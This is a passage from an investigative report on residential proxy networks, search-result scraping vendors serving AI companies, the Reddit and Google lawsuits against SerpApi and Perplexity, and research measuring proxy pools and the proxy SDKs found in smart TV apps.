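The link between OpenAI and SerpApi rests on news reports. Reddit's complaint cites two articles that The Information, a technology news outlet, published in August 2025. One reported that OpenAI was using Google's search data, and the other named ChatGPT, Perplexity and the coding tool Cursor as users of SerpApi. Reddit cites them as evidence about SerpApi and makes no claim against OpenAI, which licenses Reddit's content. In tests in spring 2026, the Duke team traced ChatGPT's answers to OpenAI's own search crawler. This finding doesn't support the reports, but it doesn't refute them either,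 because OpenAI could have stopped buying scraped results by then or used them only for kinds of questions the team did not ask, such as those about the day's news.

| Buyer | Supplier | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Browserbase | Admitted | Perplexity's reply to Cloudflare in August 2025 |
| Perplexity | SerpApi | Alleged | Reddit's complaint, supported by SerpApi's customer list |
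| Perplexity | Oxylabs or AWMProxy | Alleged, as alternatives to SerpApi | Reddit's complaint |
| OpenAI | SerpApi | Reported | The Information, August 2025 |
| Cursor | SerpApi | Reported | The Information, August 2025 |
| Nvidia, Adobe | SerpApi | Reported | Novaknown |

The only admission in the table is Perplexity's, which it made to defend itself against a different accusation. The table also depends on which companies have attracted lawsuits and press coverage, so xAI's absence does not show that it collects web pages without outside help.

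### Whether the buyer is responsible for the disguise

Reddit's users own the copyright in their posts, and Reddit holds only a non-exclusive licence, so an ordinary infringement claim would have been difficult. Reddit instead relied mainly on Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law. Section 1201 forbids circumventing a technological measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, and separately forbids selling tools for doing so. The DMCA allows "any person injured" by a violation to sue.

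Perplexity answered that it had circumvented nothing. In Reddit's account, users posted on Reddit, Google indexed the posts, the vendors scraped Google, and Perplexity received the results. Perplexity pointed out that it came last in this chain and never encountered SearchGuard. It relied on an appeals court ruling that the law prohibits breaking through digital barriers, not using the material afterwards. It also noted that Reddit's original complaint accused it of purchasing SerpApi's services, while the amended one accused it of using SerpApi's tools, a change it called a "find and replace" exercise.

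A company that uses a tool to get past a barrier may itself have circumvented it. Reddit's *Plaintiff's Consolidated Response in Opposition* (2026) describes an interface through which SerpApi customers specify when, how and at what scale the collection happens. Reddit argues that Perplexity cannot escape liability just because "someone else pushes the button". Perplexity replied that Reddit could not name a single query Perplexity had run, and that the settings Reddit described affected only the type and format of the results.

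On 31 July 2026, Judge Paul Engelmayer let most of the case proceed. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that he found Perplexity could plausibly be a direct circumventor because it set the parameters and, according to Reddit, ran the queries itself. SerpApi could be liable for supplying the tool, and had not disputed that it designed or marketed it for circumvention. The judge also rejected the argument that SearchGuard controls nothing because any person can read Google's results. He compared SearchGuard to a door that recognises the residents' faces and stays shut for everyone else.

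The judge dismissed a claim under a part of the law that covers tools for defeating copy protection, because SearchGuard controls who can access the text but not what they do with it. He also dismissed the claims for unfair competition and unjust enrichment, but kept the conspiracy claim.

At this stage, a judge must assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. The ruling therefore doesn't establish that Perplexity bought anything from SerpApi, only that Reddit can try to prove it. If the reasoning survives, though, an AI developer that orders disguised queries will find it harder to put all the responsibility on its vendor. A developer that bought a finished dataset would be in a stronger position, because it wouldn't have ordered any queries.

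Most websites have weaker barriers than SearchGuard. In December 2025, another New York judge, Sidney Stein, dismissed the publisher Ziff Davis's claim that OpenAI had circumvented the robots.txt file on Ziff Davis's sites. He held that Ziff Davis had not plausibly shown that the file effectively controls access, Search Engine Journal reports. The same claim would probably fail for a site that relies on robots.txt alone, but it might succeed for one that makes visitors pass a technical test.

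### Why Google lost where Reddit won

Google says that SerpApi evades SearchGuard, which Google built. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers has dismissed Google's complaint twice, even though its case seems simpler than that of Reddit, which had to sue over another company's defences.

Section 1201 requires the measure to control access to a copyrighted work "with the authority of the copyright owner". On 20 July 2026, the judge found that Google had not met these conditions. Google had not claimed that ordinary search results are copyrighted. *Court tosses Google's DMCA suit against scraper SerpApi* (Stan, 2026) reports that the judge treated web addresses, snippets and factual index data as public facts, and barred Google from bringing those claims again.

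Some results pages also contain a Knowledge Panel, a box that can include pictures Google has licensed from others. The pictures may well be copyrighted, but Google had not alleged that its licences gave it the owners' authority to protect them with SearchGuard. The judge gave Google 21 days to amend its complaint on this point.

Google filed an amended complaint on 10 August, the last day allowed. PPC Land's *SerpApi asks judge to end Google's scraping case over three unseen contracts* reports that, in SerpApi's view, the complaint had to identify the copyrighted works and show that their owners had authorised the barrier. Google pointed to an agreement with an unnamed "content provider", an agreement with Reddit, and its own privacy policy. In its reply, SerpApi (2026) objected that Google had neither disclosed the agreements nor quoted from them.

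On 9 November, the judge dismissed the amended complaint too, finding that Google's factual allegations were still insufficient. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping*, stresses that the judge did not declare SerpApi's scraping lawful. She gave Google until 30 November to add the missing facts about licences, ownership and particular content. News coverage up to early December does not make clear whether Google refiled, and if it did not, the case ends permanently.

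The two courts were therefore considering the same barrier and, in part, the same contract between Google and Reddit. Reddit had described specific restrictions in that contract, including a duty to protect its content, and Judge Engelmayer gave this as his reason for departing from the July ruling in California. Google had not disclosed its terms. It may have wanted to protect commercial secrets, or to avoid a fuller complaint that, as Stan notes, could force it to admit how much of the content in its results it has no licence for.

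SerpApi also argued that Google's reading of the DMCA leads to absurd penalties. The law sets damages for each act of circumvention, and SerpApi calculated that it would owe at least $7.06 trillion for its queries, according to PPC Land's *SerpApi files motion to dismiss Google's DMCA scraping lawsuit*. Novaknown reports that SerpApi has about 42 employees and takes in a few million dollars a year. The size of the sum suggests that Congress did not have search queries in mind when it wrote the penalties, but it doesn't settle whether a disguised query is a violation.

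### The case for letting scrapers in

Masnick, who writes for the technology site Techdirt, sees both lawsuits as attempts to charge for access to the open web. He argues that Google built its search engine by copying other people's websites and now wants to stop others from copying Google, and that Reddit wants to sell posts that its users wrote and still own. Khaleghy made the same complaint about Reddit in a press release from SerpApi (2026), which describes Reddit's users as people who "posted publicly, freely, and in good faith".

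The digital-rights group EFF (2026) and others made a version of this argument that goes beyond fairness to SerpApi, in Amazon's separate lawsuit against Perplexity under the American anti-hacking law. They argued that accessing public information should not count as hacking, and that giving website owners power over the tools people use to reach it would discourage useful services and weaken competition. Google competes with Perplexity at answering questions, so if Google can decide which companies may read its search results in bulk, it has some control over its rivals' supply of data.

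Google's general counsel replied in *Why we're taking legal action against SerpApi's unlawful scraping* (DeLaine Prado, 2025), accusing SerpApi of violating the decisions of websites and rights holders about who should have access to their content. Google's crawler gives its own name, so the Norwich shop can refuse it, though it would lose many customers by doing so. A fake browser is designed to prevent anyone from refusing it.

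Reddit's best reply is that it requires its licensees to remove posts that users delete, and it has no such agreement with the vendors it sued. Someone who writes about an addiction and later deletes the post has no way to find the copies that a vendor sold. Judge Engelmayer gave weight to this when he decided that Reddit had a real injury to sue over. A right to read public pages does not solve this problem, because the harm comes from keeping the text after its author has deleted it.

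The fact that a page is public does not by itself justify disguising who is scraping it. SerpApi could say that Google would block it immediately if it identified itself, which is probably true, but that is a complaint about Google's power over search, and the disguise affects people outside that dispute. If the disguise depends on household internet connections, someone who believes every public page should be free to copy may still not want their television used to relay a scraper's traffic.

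### Selling to the builders of agents

The vendors are pursuing agent developers as customers. SerpApi has marketed its search results as material for AI models, and Oxylabs sells a browser for agents. In October 2026, Source.ai owned five of the largest scraping brands. Amir (2026), in *Five of the web's biggest data-scraping brands*, puts the group at $3.6 billion and reports its claim that AI agents have quadrupled demand. The group has a commercial interest in publicising such growth. Even if the figure is right, scraping traffic through home connections may not have quadrupled, because vendors also use data centres and stored pages.

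Common ownership could make requests easier to trace, unless each brand goes on keeping its own records.

A tool connector is software that lets an AI model call an outside service while it works. The developer connects the vendor's service once, and the model then selects which searches to run and which pages to fetch, so an engineer at the developer no longer has to write the code that sends each request. In Ruth's case, the agent could request the Norwich shop's page from the vendor without anyone at the developer choosing that shop or knowing about it.

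This arrangement would test Judge Engelmayer's reasoning. He kept Perplexity in the case because the company allegedly set the parameters and ran the queries. A developer whose agent calls a vendor through a connector has set up the system that sends the queries, so it would have trouble claiming that it merely received data. It might still argue that it didn't know how the vendor would get the page. The outcome would depend on the contract, the vendor's documentation and the connector's settings, all of which a court could demand to see.

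### The people who are not in court

Reddit can now seek contracts, invoices and query logs in discovery, when each side in a lawsuit must hand over relevant documents. SerpApi's records could show whether Perplexity had an account, what it searched for and when. Perplexity complained that Reddit had given none of these details, but the defendants are the companies that would have them. The public may not see the records, because courts can keep commercial records confidential and a settlement could end the case before anyone produces them. Discovery is on hold in California.

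A lawsuit also needs a defendant who can answer it. Reddit's complaint describes AWMProxy as a "web domain" registered in California and does not name anyone behind it. It alleges that a Russian entity formerly ran the service in connection with a botnet that went offline in 2021. Ars Technica's *Lawsuit* says its reporter could not immediately reach AWMProxy for comment. The July ruling dealt with SerpApi and Perplexity, the two defendants that had asked the judge to dismiss the case.

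The pleadings are vaguest about the IP addresses. Reddit alleges that SerpApi uses proxies, but does not establish who supplies them or whether they run through homes. Oxylabs has a clearer connection to homes because it advertised New York proxies "with residential IP addresses" and more than 62,000 addresses in the state or city. But the advertisement doesn't show that any particular Google query went through a home.

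No device owner is a party to either case. If Colin's television had sent some of the 3.1 billion queries, neither lawsuit would require anyone to tell him, and neither concerns whether he agreed. He would also struggle to bring his own claim under the same law, because the court tied the phrase "any person injured" to the law's purpose of making digital networks safe for copyrighted material. Colin's injury would be a used-up data allowance or a warning from his internet provider.

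In a footnote to its amended complaint, Reddit says that in January 2026 it noticed certain residential IP addresses requesting far more data than a person would. It suspected that one of the defendants was now scraping its site directly, but it could not name the customer behind the addresses. Perplexity replied that nothing except Reddit's suspicion tied the requests to any defendant.

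## Measurements of proxy networks and the traffic they carry

Reddit could observe its suspicious visitors only from the website's end, where a request relayed through a home connection looks like the household's own. Researchers can learn more by buying access to a proxy network, sending requests through it to their own servers, and recording the addresses the requests come from. This method reveals millions of addresses but none of the other customers' traffic. To see that traffic, researchers can run exit nodes themselves, though they capture only the small part that happens to pass through their machines.

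### Buying access and collecting addresses

Mi and colleagues used the first method in 2017. They sent each request to a unique web address that encoded the time and the name of the proxy service, so the count could not include other visits. Their 62 million requests came from 6.18 million IP addresses in 238 countries and regions. A classifier trained on IP address registrations and domain records classified 95% of these addresses as residential. Luminati advertised 30 million IP addresses at the time, but the team found only about 4 million in 16 million requests through its network.

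*Your Phone is My Proxy* (Mi, Tang and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to nine services and found 625,000 addresses on mobile phone networks. *An Extensive Study of Residential Proxies in China* (Yang and colleagues, 2022) examined the Chinese market, where some services have no gateway and give customers exit addresses so that they can contact the devices directly. This makes the exit nodes easier to find, and Clark and colleagues note that researchers can identify them from historical records of which domain names pointed to which addresses. *Inside Residential IP Proxies* (Chiapponi, Dacier and Thonnard, 2023) reports that Yang's team also traced three apparently separate services to one operator.

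| Study | Data from | Distinct addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Mi and colleagues, first study | 2017 | 6.18 million |
| Mi and colleagues, phone study | 2019 | over 8 million |
| Yang and colleagues | 2021 | over 9 million, more than 4 million of them in China |
| Chiapponi and colleagues | January to May 2022 | over 13 million |
| Huang and colleagues | June to December 2022 | 2.12 million |

The totals do not measure the market's growth, because they depend on which services a team could access, how many requests it sent and for how long. Huang and colleagues bought from only two services, PacketStream and IPRoyal. Only 11.87% of the addresses they found appear in the three earlier collections, so a website that had kept all three lists would not have recognised the rest. Those remaining addresses did not necessarily belong to new devices, since households change addresses and services recruit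 different households.

Chiapponi and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments. They placed 22 machines in 11 locations, from Oregon to the United Arab Emirates, and had them send one another 69.9 million requests over 110 days through Bright Data, Oxylabs, Proxyrack and Smartproxy. More than 60% of the addresses they saw through Oxylabs also appeared through Smartproxy, and vice versa. The two services used different gateways, and the team could not establish why their addresses overlapped. Adding up the pools that sellers advertise will therefore count many addresses twice.

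The team estimated the size of each pool by plotting how many new addresses it found each day and extending the curve to where it levelled off. Oxylabs advertised 100 million addresses, but its curve levelled off at about 14 million. Smartproxy advertised 40 million, and its curve reached about 15 million. Proxyrack advertised 4 million, but its curve passed 8 million. The method gives only an order of magnitude, because it assumes that the supply of new addresses runs out, but the gap for Oxylabs is too wide for the shape of the curve alone to explain.

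Almost none of this reuse shows up at a single website. About half of the Oxylabs addresses appeared more than once across the whole experiment, but only about 1.5% did so between any one pair of machines. Chiapponi and colleagues conclude that the services deliberately avoid sending a customer to the same website twice from one address, but chance alone could explain the low figure. Each pair exchanged about 46,000 requests through Oxylabs, and that many random draws from the 6.66 million addresses observed would repeat only about 160 of them, or 0.3%. Either way, the Norwich shop would learn little from its own log about which addresses belong to a proxy network, and would learn much more by pooling logs with other websites.

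In a second experiment, the team sent requests to a server that never acknowledged them. Each of the three services tested retried from other homes, using three or four addresses on average, usually in different countries. The services are apparently designed on the assumption that the exit node is at fault. If the Norwich shop's server stopped acknowledging connections under the nine thousand requests, the proxy network might therefore have retried through more homes.

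### Running exit nodes and watching the traffic

The second method is to record customers' traffic directly. Huang and colleagues ran exit nodes for PacketStream, IPRoyal and Honeygain, some on machines at an American university and others on rented Chinese servers that their hosts advertised as residential. Between 3 June and 31 December 2022, they recorded 3.3 terabytes of traffic in 116 million connections.

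The researchers were also buying access to PacketStream and IPRoyal during the same months, and 2,584 of the 58.5 million requests they sent as customers came out through their own exit nodes. The destination, time and size matched in each case, which is good evidence that the exit nodes were relaying customer traffic. A few exit nodes see only a small share of that traffic, however, and these caught about one in 22,600 of the researchers' requests.

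As in Colin's case, the recordings usually identified the websites but never the customers. They rarely showed the pages, because a program opening a secure connection normally sends only the website's name unencrypted.

The team sorted the thousand most visited website names into categories. These names accounted for 88% of the web data.

| Kind of website | Share of web connections | Share of web data |
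|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 29.3% | 20.4% |
| Business and consumer services | 12.1% | 23.2% |
| Computers, electronics and technology | 8.6% | 13.6% |
| Arts and entertainment | 1.9% | 7.6% |
| Search engines | 2.9% | 3.8% |

Amazon's Japanese site received 8.7% of the connections. On one day in November 2022, a single exit node carried 78,405 connections to the login system of the American phone company AT&T. This traffic looks more like password guessing than price monitoring, though encryption hid its contents.

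Huang and colleagues call most of the proxy traffic to popular websites suspicious, partly because of the price of proxy access. IPRoyal charged $7 per gigabyte, while an ordinary VPN cost $6 a month for unlimited traffic. This difference makes it unlikely that many customers were private individuals browsing the web, but it doesn't distinguish fraud from commercial scraping, because a company that collects prices would also pay for addresses that shops don't block.

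The evidence of abuse is stronger for email. Attempts to deliver mail made up only 2.9% of the connections and 0.5% of the data, but they contained 549,424 messages, all of which matched spam templates that the team had identified. The messages were addressed to 2.29 million recipients, and 86% of the messages were meant to spread malware.

The Chinese exit nodes also carried visits to 73 sensitive systems that ran on unusual ports and had no domain names, so visitors had to know each system's numeric address to reach it. At least 27 were control panels for physical equipment, including water systems, power plants and airports. The visits may have been attacks or preparation for them, but the team did not establish what the visitors did there.

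The study also reports that threat databases had flagged 15.27% of the destination addresses as malicious, but this figure needs more caution. Nearly all of the flags came from one database, IBM's X-Force, which listed 14.88% of the addresses, while VirusTotal listed 0.68%. With a gap that large, the figure reflects differences between the databases more than the behavior of the proxies' customers.

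Earlier studies reported a different mix. In their first study, Mi and colleagues used a security company's logs from 67 programs that had relayed the researchers' requests, and found that three quarters of the busiest destinations were connected with advertising. In the later phone study, Mi and colleagues criticised this evidence because the logs mixed relayed traffic with the programs' other traffic, such as that from displaying advertisements. After separating the two, they still found that suspected advertising fraud made up the largest part of the relayed traffic.

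Shopping sites ranked first in 2022, but this does not establish that scraping had replaced fraud, because the studies covered different services. PacketStream supplied 93% of the data that Huang and colleagues recorded, so their results describe PacketStream in late 2022 fairly well but are much less representative of the rest of the trade.

Internet providers could in principle look for relayed traffic themselves. Huang and colleagues trained software to recognise it from the first five packets of a connection. In tests, the software caught 93% of relayed connections and wrongly flagged 4% of the others. If a provider applied it to 10,000 connections, of which 100 were relayed, it would catch 93 of those and wrongly flag about 400 others, so about four in five alarms would be false. A provider could reduce the errors by looking for homes that set off many alarms, but a single alarm would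 be poor grounds for sending a customer a warning.

### Why 250 million addresses are not 250 million devices

Spur, which sells data that helps websites recognise proxies, reports the largest recent count, 250 million residential proxy IP addresses in 90 days. This figure is hard to interpret, mainly because of how often a household's IP address changes.

If every device relayed traffic for the whole 90 days and got a new address from its internet provider every ten days, each device would account for about nine addresses. At that rate, 250 million addresses would correspond to about 28 million devices.

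Böck, Levin and colleagues, in *How to Count Bots in Longitudinal Datasets of IP Addresses* (2023), add a correction for addresses that a device already held when the count began. In this example, a device starts with one address and changes it nine times, so it appears under ten addresses rather than nine. If *A* is the number of addresses, *T* the length of the count and *d* the time a device keeps an address, then

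devices ≈ *A* × *d* / (*d* + *T*).

With *A* = 250 million, *d* = 10 days and *T* = 90 days, this gives 25 million. The correction matters much less than the choice of *d*:

| Time a device keeps an address | Devices behind 250 million addresses |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 2.7 million |
| 10 days | 25 million |
| 30 days | 62.5 million |
| 90 days | 125 million |

No single row applies worldwide, because networks change their addresses at different rates. Telefónica in Spain changes about 90% of its addresses every 24 hours, while Bell Canada follows no clear schedule. Böck and colleagues therefore calculate each network separately and add up the results. In a 28-day test on two known botnets, their method was 52% and 69% more accurate than the best existing methods. Doing the same for Spur's total would require knowing how many of the 250 million addresses were in each network.

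The formula also assumes that each device stays in the network for all 90 days. A television whose owner deletes the puzzle game after a week contributes only one or two addresses, so it is counted as a tenth or a fifth of a device. If many devices stay only briefly, 25 million is closer to the number relaying traffic on a typical day than to the number that did so at some point in the 90 days.

Shared addresses bias the count the other way, making it too low. *Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address Reuse* distinguishes addresses that pass from one user to another over time from those that several users share at once. Mobile companies, and some home internet providers, put many customers behind one public address. If ten of those customers have a proxy SDK on their phones, a researcher's server records only one address. A home with exit nodes on both a television and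 a laptop also counts once. If an average of two exit nodes shared each of Spur's addresses at a time, the estimate of 25 million would double.

Nobody has measured that average for proxy networks as a whole. Mi and colleagues rarely examined an address twice, but among those they did, they found 195 with different devices behind them. They treated their 6.18 million addresses as an upper limit on the number of devices. That assumption is reasonable where addresses change often and few households share them, but less safe for mobile networks, where sharing is common.

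Sharing also distorts judgements about individual addresses. Yang's team found signs of cryptojacking, the secret use of a device to mine cryptocurrency, at 63% of the Chinese proxy addresses. Another device behind the same address could have done the mining, or the address could have belonged to somebody else at the time, so 63% is not necessarily the share of exit nodes that carried mining software.

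The Digital Citizens Alliance, an American group that campaigns against online crime and piracy, puts the number of affected connections in the United States at 20 million. If each were a separate home, that would be about one American household in seven. The figure is hard to reconcile with an estimate of 25 to 28 million devices worldwide, because the United States supplied only 6.4% of the addresses that Huang and colleagues collected. The same share of Spur's 250 million addresses would be 16 million. The Alliance's total is therefore close to what a count of American addresses would give. For it to be a count of homes, the American share would have to be much larger or addresses would have to change much less often.

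### Counting installed software instead

Security software can count devices directly rather than by their IP addresses. Gen, which makes Norton and Avast, looked for software from 18 proxy providers on the Windows computers it protects. Corrons and Rubín of Gen reported the results for September 2026.

| Provider | Active Windows users |
|---|---|
| Bright Data | about 1.47 million |
| Hola | about 664,000 |
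| NetNut | about 474,000 |
| Honeygain | about 68,000 |
| Infatica | about 56,000 |
| Each of the others | fewer than 11,000 |

The first three make up about 94% of the total, which implies roughly 2.8 million installations. A person with two of these programs may appear twice, so the number of computers could be somewhat lower. India had the most, with about 294,000, followed by Vietnam with 177,000. The United States came tenth with about 56,000, far below the Digital Citizens Alliance's figure of 20 million.

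Much of that gap arises because Gen counted only its own customers' Windows computers. The count excludes phones, televisions, routers and proxy SDKs inside other programs, so Colin's television would not be in it. The geographical ranking also depends on where people use Gen's products. As a minimum, the count is more reliable than any estimate derived from IP addresses, because Gen found the software on each machine. The large share held by three providers also suggests that, on Windows, a few companies could be held accountable for most of the supply.

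Gen also says it blocked 20.8 million attacks associated with these proxy networks between January and mid-September 2026, including 5.15 million phishing attacks and 1.26 million involving malicious advertising. Gen has an interest in reporting large totals because it sells the protection. More importantly, the total cannot show whether the proxy software caused the attacks, since people who install bandwidth-sharing apps may also visit riskier websites. A fairer test would compare their rate of blocked attacks with that of similar users who have no proxy software.

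### How much of the traffic comes from AI companies

These measurements do not show how much of the traffic comes from AI customers. Huang and colleagues had the best view of the traffic, but they could not attribute any connection to a named customer. The website name visible at the exit node is the same whether a visit to Amazon's Japanese site serves a rival shop, a reseller, an AI developer collecting training data or an agent answering a question about headphones.

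Their recording also ended on 31 December 2022, a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it can serve as a baseline from before agents became common. Repeating the study today could show whether the mix of websites has changed. More visits to news sites and reference works would be consistent with growing demand from AI developers, but would not prove it, because other customers want those pages too.

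Proxy companies' records might not identify the AI developer behind the traffic either, because they may name only the scraping vendor working for it. Neither the proxy company nor the vendor has much reason to publish its records. Sellers' descriptions of how their proxies are used are a weak substitute. hCaptcha's *Are all residential proxy services criminal organizations?* (2025) reports a wide gap between the uses that proxy companies advertise and the traffic hCaptcha observed. But hCaptcha sells bot detection, so it too has a commercial interest in how this traffic is described.

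Researchers could test whether a particular AI service uses a particular proxy network. They would run exit nodes in the network, ask the service about pages on their own website (as the KAUST team did), and watch for the resulting requests at those nodes. They would have to put the tag for each question in the domain name, because encryption hides the rest of the web address from an exit node.

The KAUST team recorded 8,286 requests from xAI's fetcher. Even if all of them had gone through the two networks that Huang and colleagues bought access to, exit nodes that catch one request in 22,600 would probably have caught none. To expect ten matches, researchers would need about 226,000 requests or many more exit nodes. Buying proxy access and comparing addresses would take fewer requests, but the addresses would have to be observed at nearly the same time. In their first study, Mi and colleagues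 counted an address as shared by two services only if it appeared in both within the same hour.

### Researchers as customers and carriers

Running more exit nodes would also mean relaying more criminal traffic. While Huang and colleagues were recording, their machines delivered 104,299 spam messages to about 940,000 people. The team says it could not block the spam because it did not know in advance what customers would send, and it discovered the messages only when it analysed the data after recording ended. The team's university ethics board had exempted the study from approval.

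That defence is only partly convincing. Earlier studies had found that criminals used these networks, and exit nodes could have refused all outgoing mail with little loss to the research. The paper recommends this for future studies. The team tried to limit other harms by restricting access to the recordings, telling its researchers to disregard personal details, and writing to the operators of the 33 sensitive systems for which it could find a contact. No operator had given a concrete response by the time of publication.

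Buying access raises a different problem because the research traffic passes through other people's homes. In their first study, Mi and colleagues sent requests only to their own websites, but they also probed the exit nodes to identify the types of device. Three of the five services let customers direct requests back at the exit node, and the team used this to look behind the home routers at 35,808 addresses. It limited the rate of its probes and published only totals. The device owners had no say in the probing, and the team concluded that some had probably never knowingly joined the network. The team also paid the five services a total of $2,800.

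Of the four companies in the 2022 experiment, only Bright Data questioned Chiapponi and colleagues before giving them access. It held a recorded interview and approved the plan, then suspended the account 13 days after the experiment began. It said that sending requests to the researchers' own machines could expose its users' IP addresses, and it asked for the name of a company helping with the research. The team refused because that company was a victim of scraping and naming it might have affected the results. Bright Data then closed the account and refunded the team.

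Bright Data's concern for privacy was legitimate, though every website its customers visit also receives those addresses. Because the company closed the account, the team collected only about 2.4 million requests through it, compared with more than 22 million through each of the others, and had to leave it out of the estimates of pool size. Honeygain also turned down Huang and colleagues as customers after a background check. Strict customer screening is desirable in a proxy company, but it also means that the most careful companies receive the least outside scrutiny.

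Some researchers use proxy networks to study other subjects. In *Pathfinder*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2024) rented Proxyrack's exit nodes to test internet censorship from 144,418 vantage points in 120 countries. They sent requests containing the names of banned websites to their own servers and checked whether a censor interfered. They used each exit node no more than once a week and never contacted the banned sites. Even so, a censor monitoring the connection would have seen a request for a banned site coming from a particular household.

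Liang and colleagues relied on Proxyrack's statement that the device owners had opted in and knew about this kind of use. In 2017, Mi and colleagues had found no place where Proxyrack recruited volunteers, and had traced some of its traffic to 33 programs of a kind that security companies classify as potentially unwanted. Proxyrack may have changed its recruitment since then, but Liang and colleagues had only the company's word that the owners had consented. A scraping vendor or an AI developer would be in the same position.

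## Devices whose owners agreed: software analysis, app scans and surveys

Proxyrack assured Liang and colleagues that the people whose connections it sold had opted in. Other proxy companies give their customers similar assurances. Oxylabs describes its pool as "consenting, informed users who are fairly compensated", which is three claims. Someone who presses a button marked "accept" has consented in a minimal sense. To be informed, that person would also have to know roughly what will pass through the connection, how much, for how long, and what could go wrong. Whether the payment is fair depends partly on what the company charges for the connection.

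Suppose Colin did press a button on his remote control to get rid of the adverts in his puzzle game. What he agreed to depends on the software behind the button, and researchers have analysed several examples of this software.

### What the software does after someone accepts

Include Security's June 2026 study of the iPhone version of Bright Data's SDK is the most detailed so far. The researchers found that the SDK continuously sends status reports to the company. They also found a publicly accessible settings file with the rules for when a phone may relay traffic.

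Under those rules, a phone counts as idle if its processor load is at most 70%, its memory use is at most 90% and its battery is at least 20% full, even if its owner is reading the screen or talking on the phone. This makes engineering sense, since fetching a web page uses little of a modern phone's capacity, but most people would take "idle" to mean that they had put the phone down.

Bright Data told a reporter that the SDK works only when a device is idle, plugged in and on Wi-Fi. But one of the iPhone settings allows relaying over Wi-Fi on battery power. The company may have been describing a newer version of the SDK, or the version for televisions, which have no battery.

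Include Security also found that relayed traffic on an iPhone could bypass the user's VPN. In its statement to Techopedia's *Smart Televisions Loan Residential Bandwidth to AI Data-Scraping Projects*, Bright Data called this a bug and promised an update that would drop a device from the network while its VPN was on. Such an update would stop the bypass whether or not it was intentional. Bright Data denied trying to hide the SDK, saying that VPN routes have no value to a network that relies on home connections. That is true, but it also gives the company a commercial reason to bypass the VPN, because a request sent through a VPN company's data centre would not sell at a residential price.

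The study's 30-day traffic recording missed the connection that carries customers' jobs, because that connection bypassed the researchers' equipment too. The recording covered only the SDK's other web traffic. The study is therefore good evidence of the rules and the status reports, but it does not measure how much data the test phones relayed or for whom.

In the summer of 2026, the security firm mnemonic logged the names of the websites that customers reached through a Bright Data exit node in its laboratory. The most frequent included TikTok, YouTube's video servers, Etsy, Walmart and a German drinks retailer. LinkedIn also received many requests. Requests to a University of Pennsylvania site that lists online books led the researchers to suspect that somebody was collecting AI training data. The timing of some visits to Google and Microsoft login pages fitted the harvesting of LinkedIn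 profiles better than attempts to take over accounts, which the visits had at first resembled. mnemonic concluded that most of the traffic appeared legitimate on the surface, but cautioned that one exit node carries a tiny part of the network's traffic.

### "Occasionally" and 200 gigabytes

A Roku television app called Petflix asked viewers to let Bright Data "occasionally use your device's free resources and IP address" in return for fewer adverts. Include Security compared the word "occasionally" with the SDK's settings, which set a monthly Wi-Fi limit of 200 GB. A device that used its whole allowance would relay an average of about 0.6 megabits per second, day and night.

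The comparison combines two products, taking the word from a Roku app and the limit from the iPhone settings. The limit also doesn't show how much data devices actually relay. Bright Data told Techopedia that 200 GB was a theoretical maximum, that the average device on Wi-Fi relayed 50 MB in 24 hours, and that only three devices had passed 100 GB in the previous 30 days. It also said it had stopped supporting Roku long before.

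The settings file also contains a table of limits by country.

| Country | Minimum battery | Daily limit | Monthly limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uzbekistan, Oman | 1% | 1 GB | 30 GB |
| Qatar, United Arab Emirates | 20% | 40 MB | 250 MB |
| Everywhere else | 20% | 50 MB | 500 MB |

The table's 500 MB default more likely limits mobile data than traffic over the home connection, which is how Include Security read it. A few hundred megabytes of mobile data can cost the user money, and Bright Data's own figures make a 500 MB cap on home traffic unlikely. An average of 50 MB a day comes to 1.5 GB a month, three times the default, and no device could have passed 100 GB under such a cap. If the default covers only mobile data, the only monthly limit the file sets for a phone on home Wi-Fi is 200 GB.

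An independent measurement suggests that traffic varies widely around the average. For *A First Look at User-Installed Residential Proxies From a Network Operator's Perspective*, Khan, Chiapponi and colleagues ran eight bandwidth-sharing programs on separate Windows machines at a Dutch university, using IP addresses that databases classed as residential. One of the programs, Bright Data's free VPN, relayed 190 GB between 7 March and 16 July 2024. That is about 1.45 GB a day, or 29 times the average that Bright Data gave two years later.

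The university's machine was always on and had a very fast connection, so it was not a typical household computer. But a television left in standby is also always on, which makes it more like the university's machine in that respect than like a phone that its owner takes out every morning. Even if an average that includes phones is correct, Colin may learn little from it about his television. Bright Data could resolve this by publishing separate figures for televisions, including the share of devices above 10 GB as well as above 100 GB.

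Even 50 MB a day is a fair number of visits. The VPN machine's 190 GB came in 1.1 million recorded flows of data. At the same average size, 50 MB would be about 290 flows a day, or one every five minutes. If the researchers' software counted the two directions of each connection separately, that would be one connection every ten minutes. Some people would call that occasional, but Colin can't judge, because the screen shows no number.

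### A third of the television apps

App scans can measure how common proxy SDKs are, which analysis of a single SDK can't. *Nearly Half of LG Smart TV Apps Are Laced with Proxies* (Sutter, 2026) reports a scan by the security company Spur, which downloaded 6,038 LG and Samsung TV apps, unpacked them and searched the files for known components from Bright Data, Massive and Honeygain. Spur found at least one of these components in 2,058 apps. Help Net Security's *Residential proxy SDKs are hiding in LG and Samsung smart TV apps* gives the rates as 42.5% for LG, 26.9% for Samsung and 34.1% overall.

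Many of the apps were screensavers, clocks and simple games. Bright Data's own names were listed as the publisher of 367 apps, about 18% of the total, and Honeygain's as the publisher of another 16. Sutter suspects that some exist mainly to give the SDK somewhere to run. Their plainness would fit that explanation, though a proxy company might also publish sample apps to show developers how its product works.

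The 34.1% is a share of apps and can't be converted into a share of households, because an app that ten people installed counts as much as one on ten million televisions. Finding a component inside an app also doesn't prove that the component is running, so Spur's introduction goes further than its method allows when it describes all 2,058 apps as "selling your IP address".

mnemonic showed why the difference matters. Its researchers gained full control of a Samsung television and examined games from Play.Works, a publisher that adapts titles such as Pac-Man and Tetris for television. The games contained Bright Data's SDK, but it was switched off in most of them. On starting, each game asked a Play.Works server for its settings, and one line in the reply decided whether to wake the SDK. The line was present for a football puzzle game and absent for Pac-Man, which Samsung was promoting as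 an Editor's Choice.

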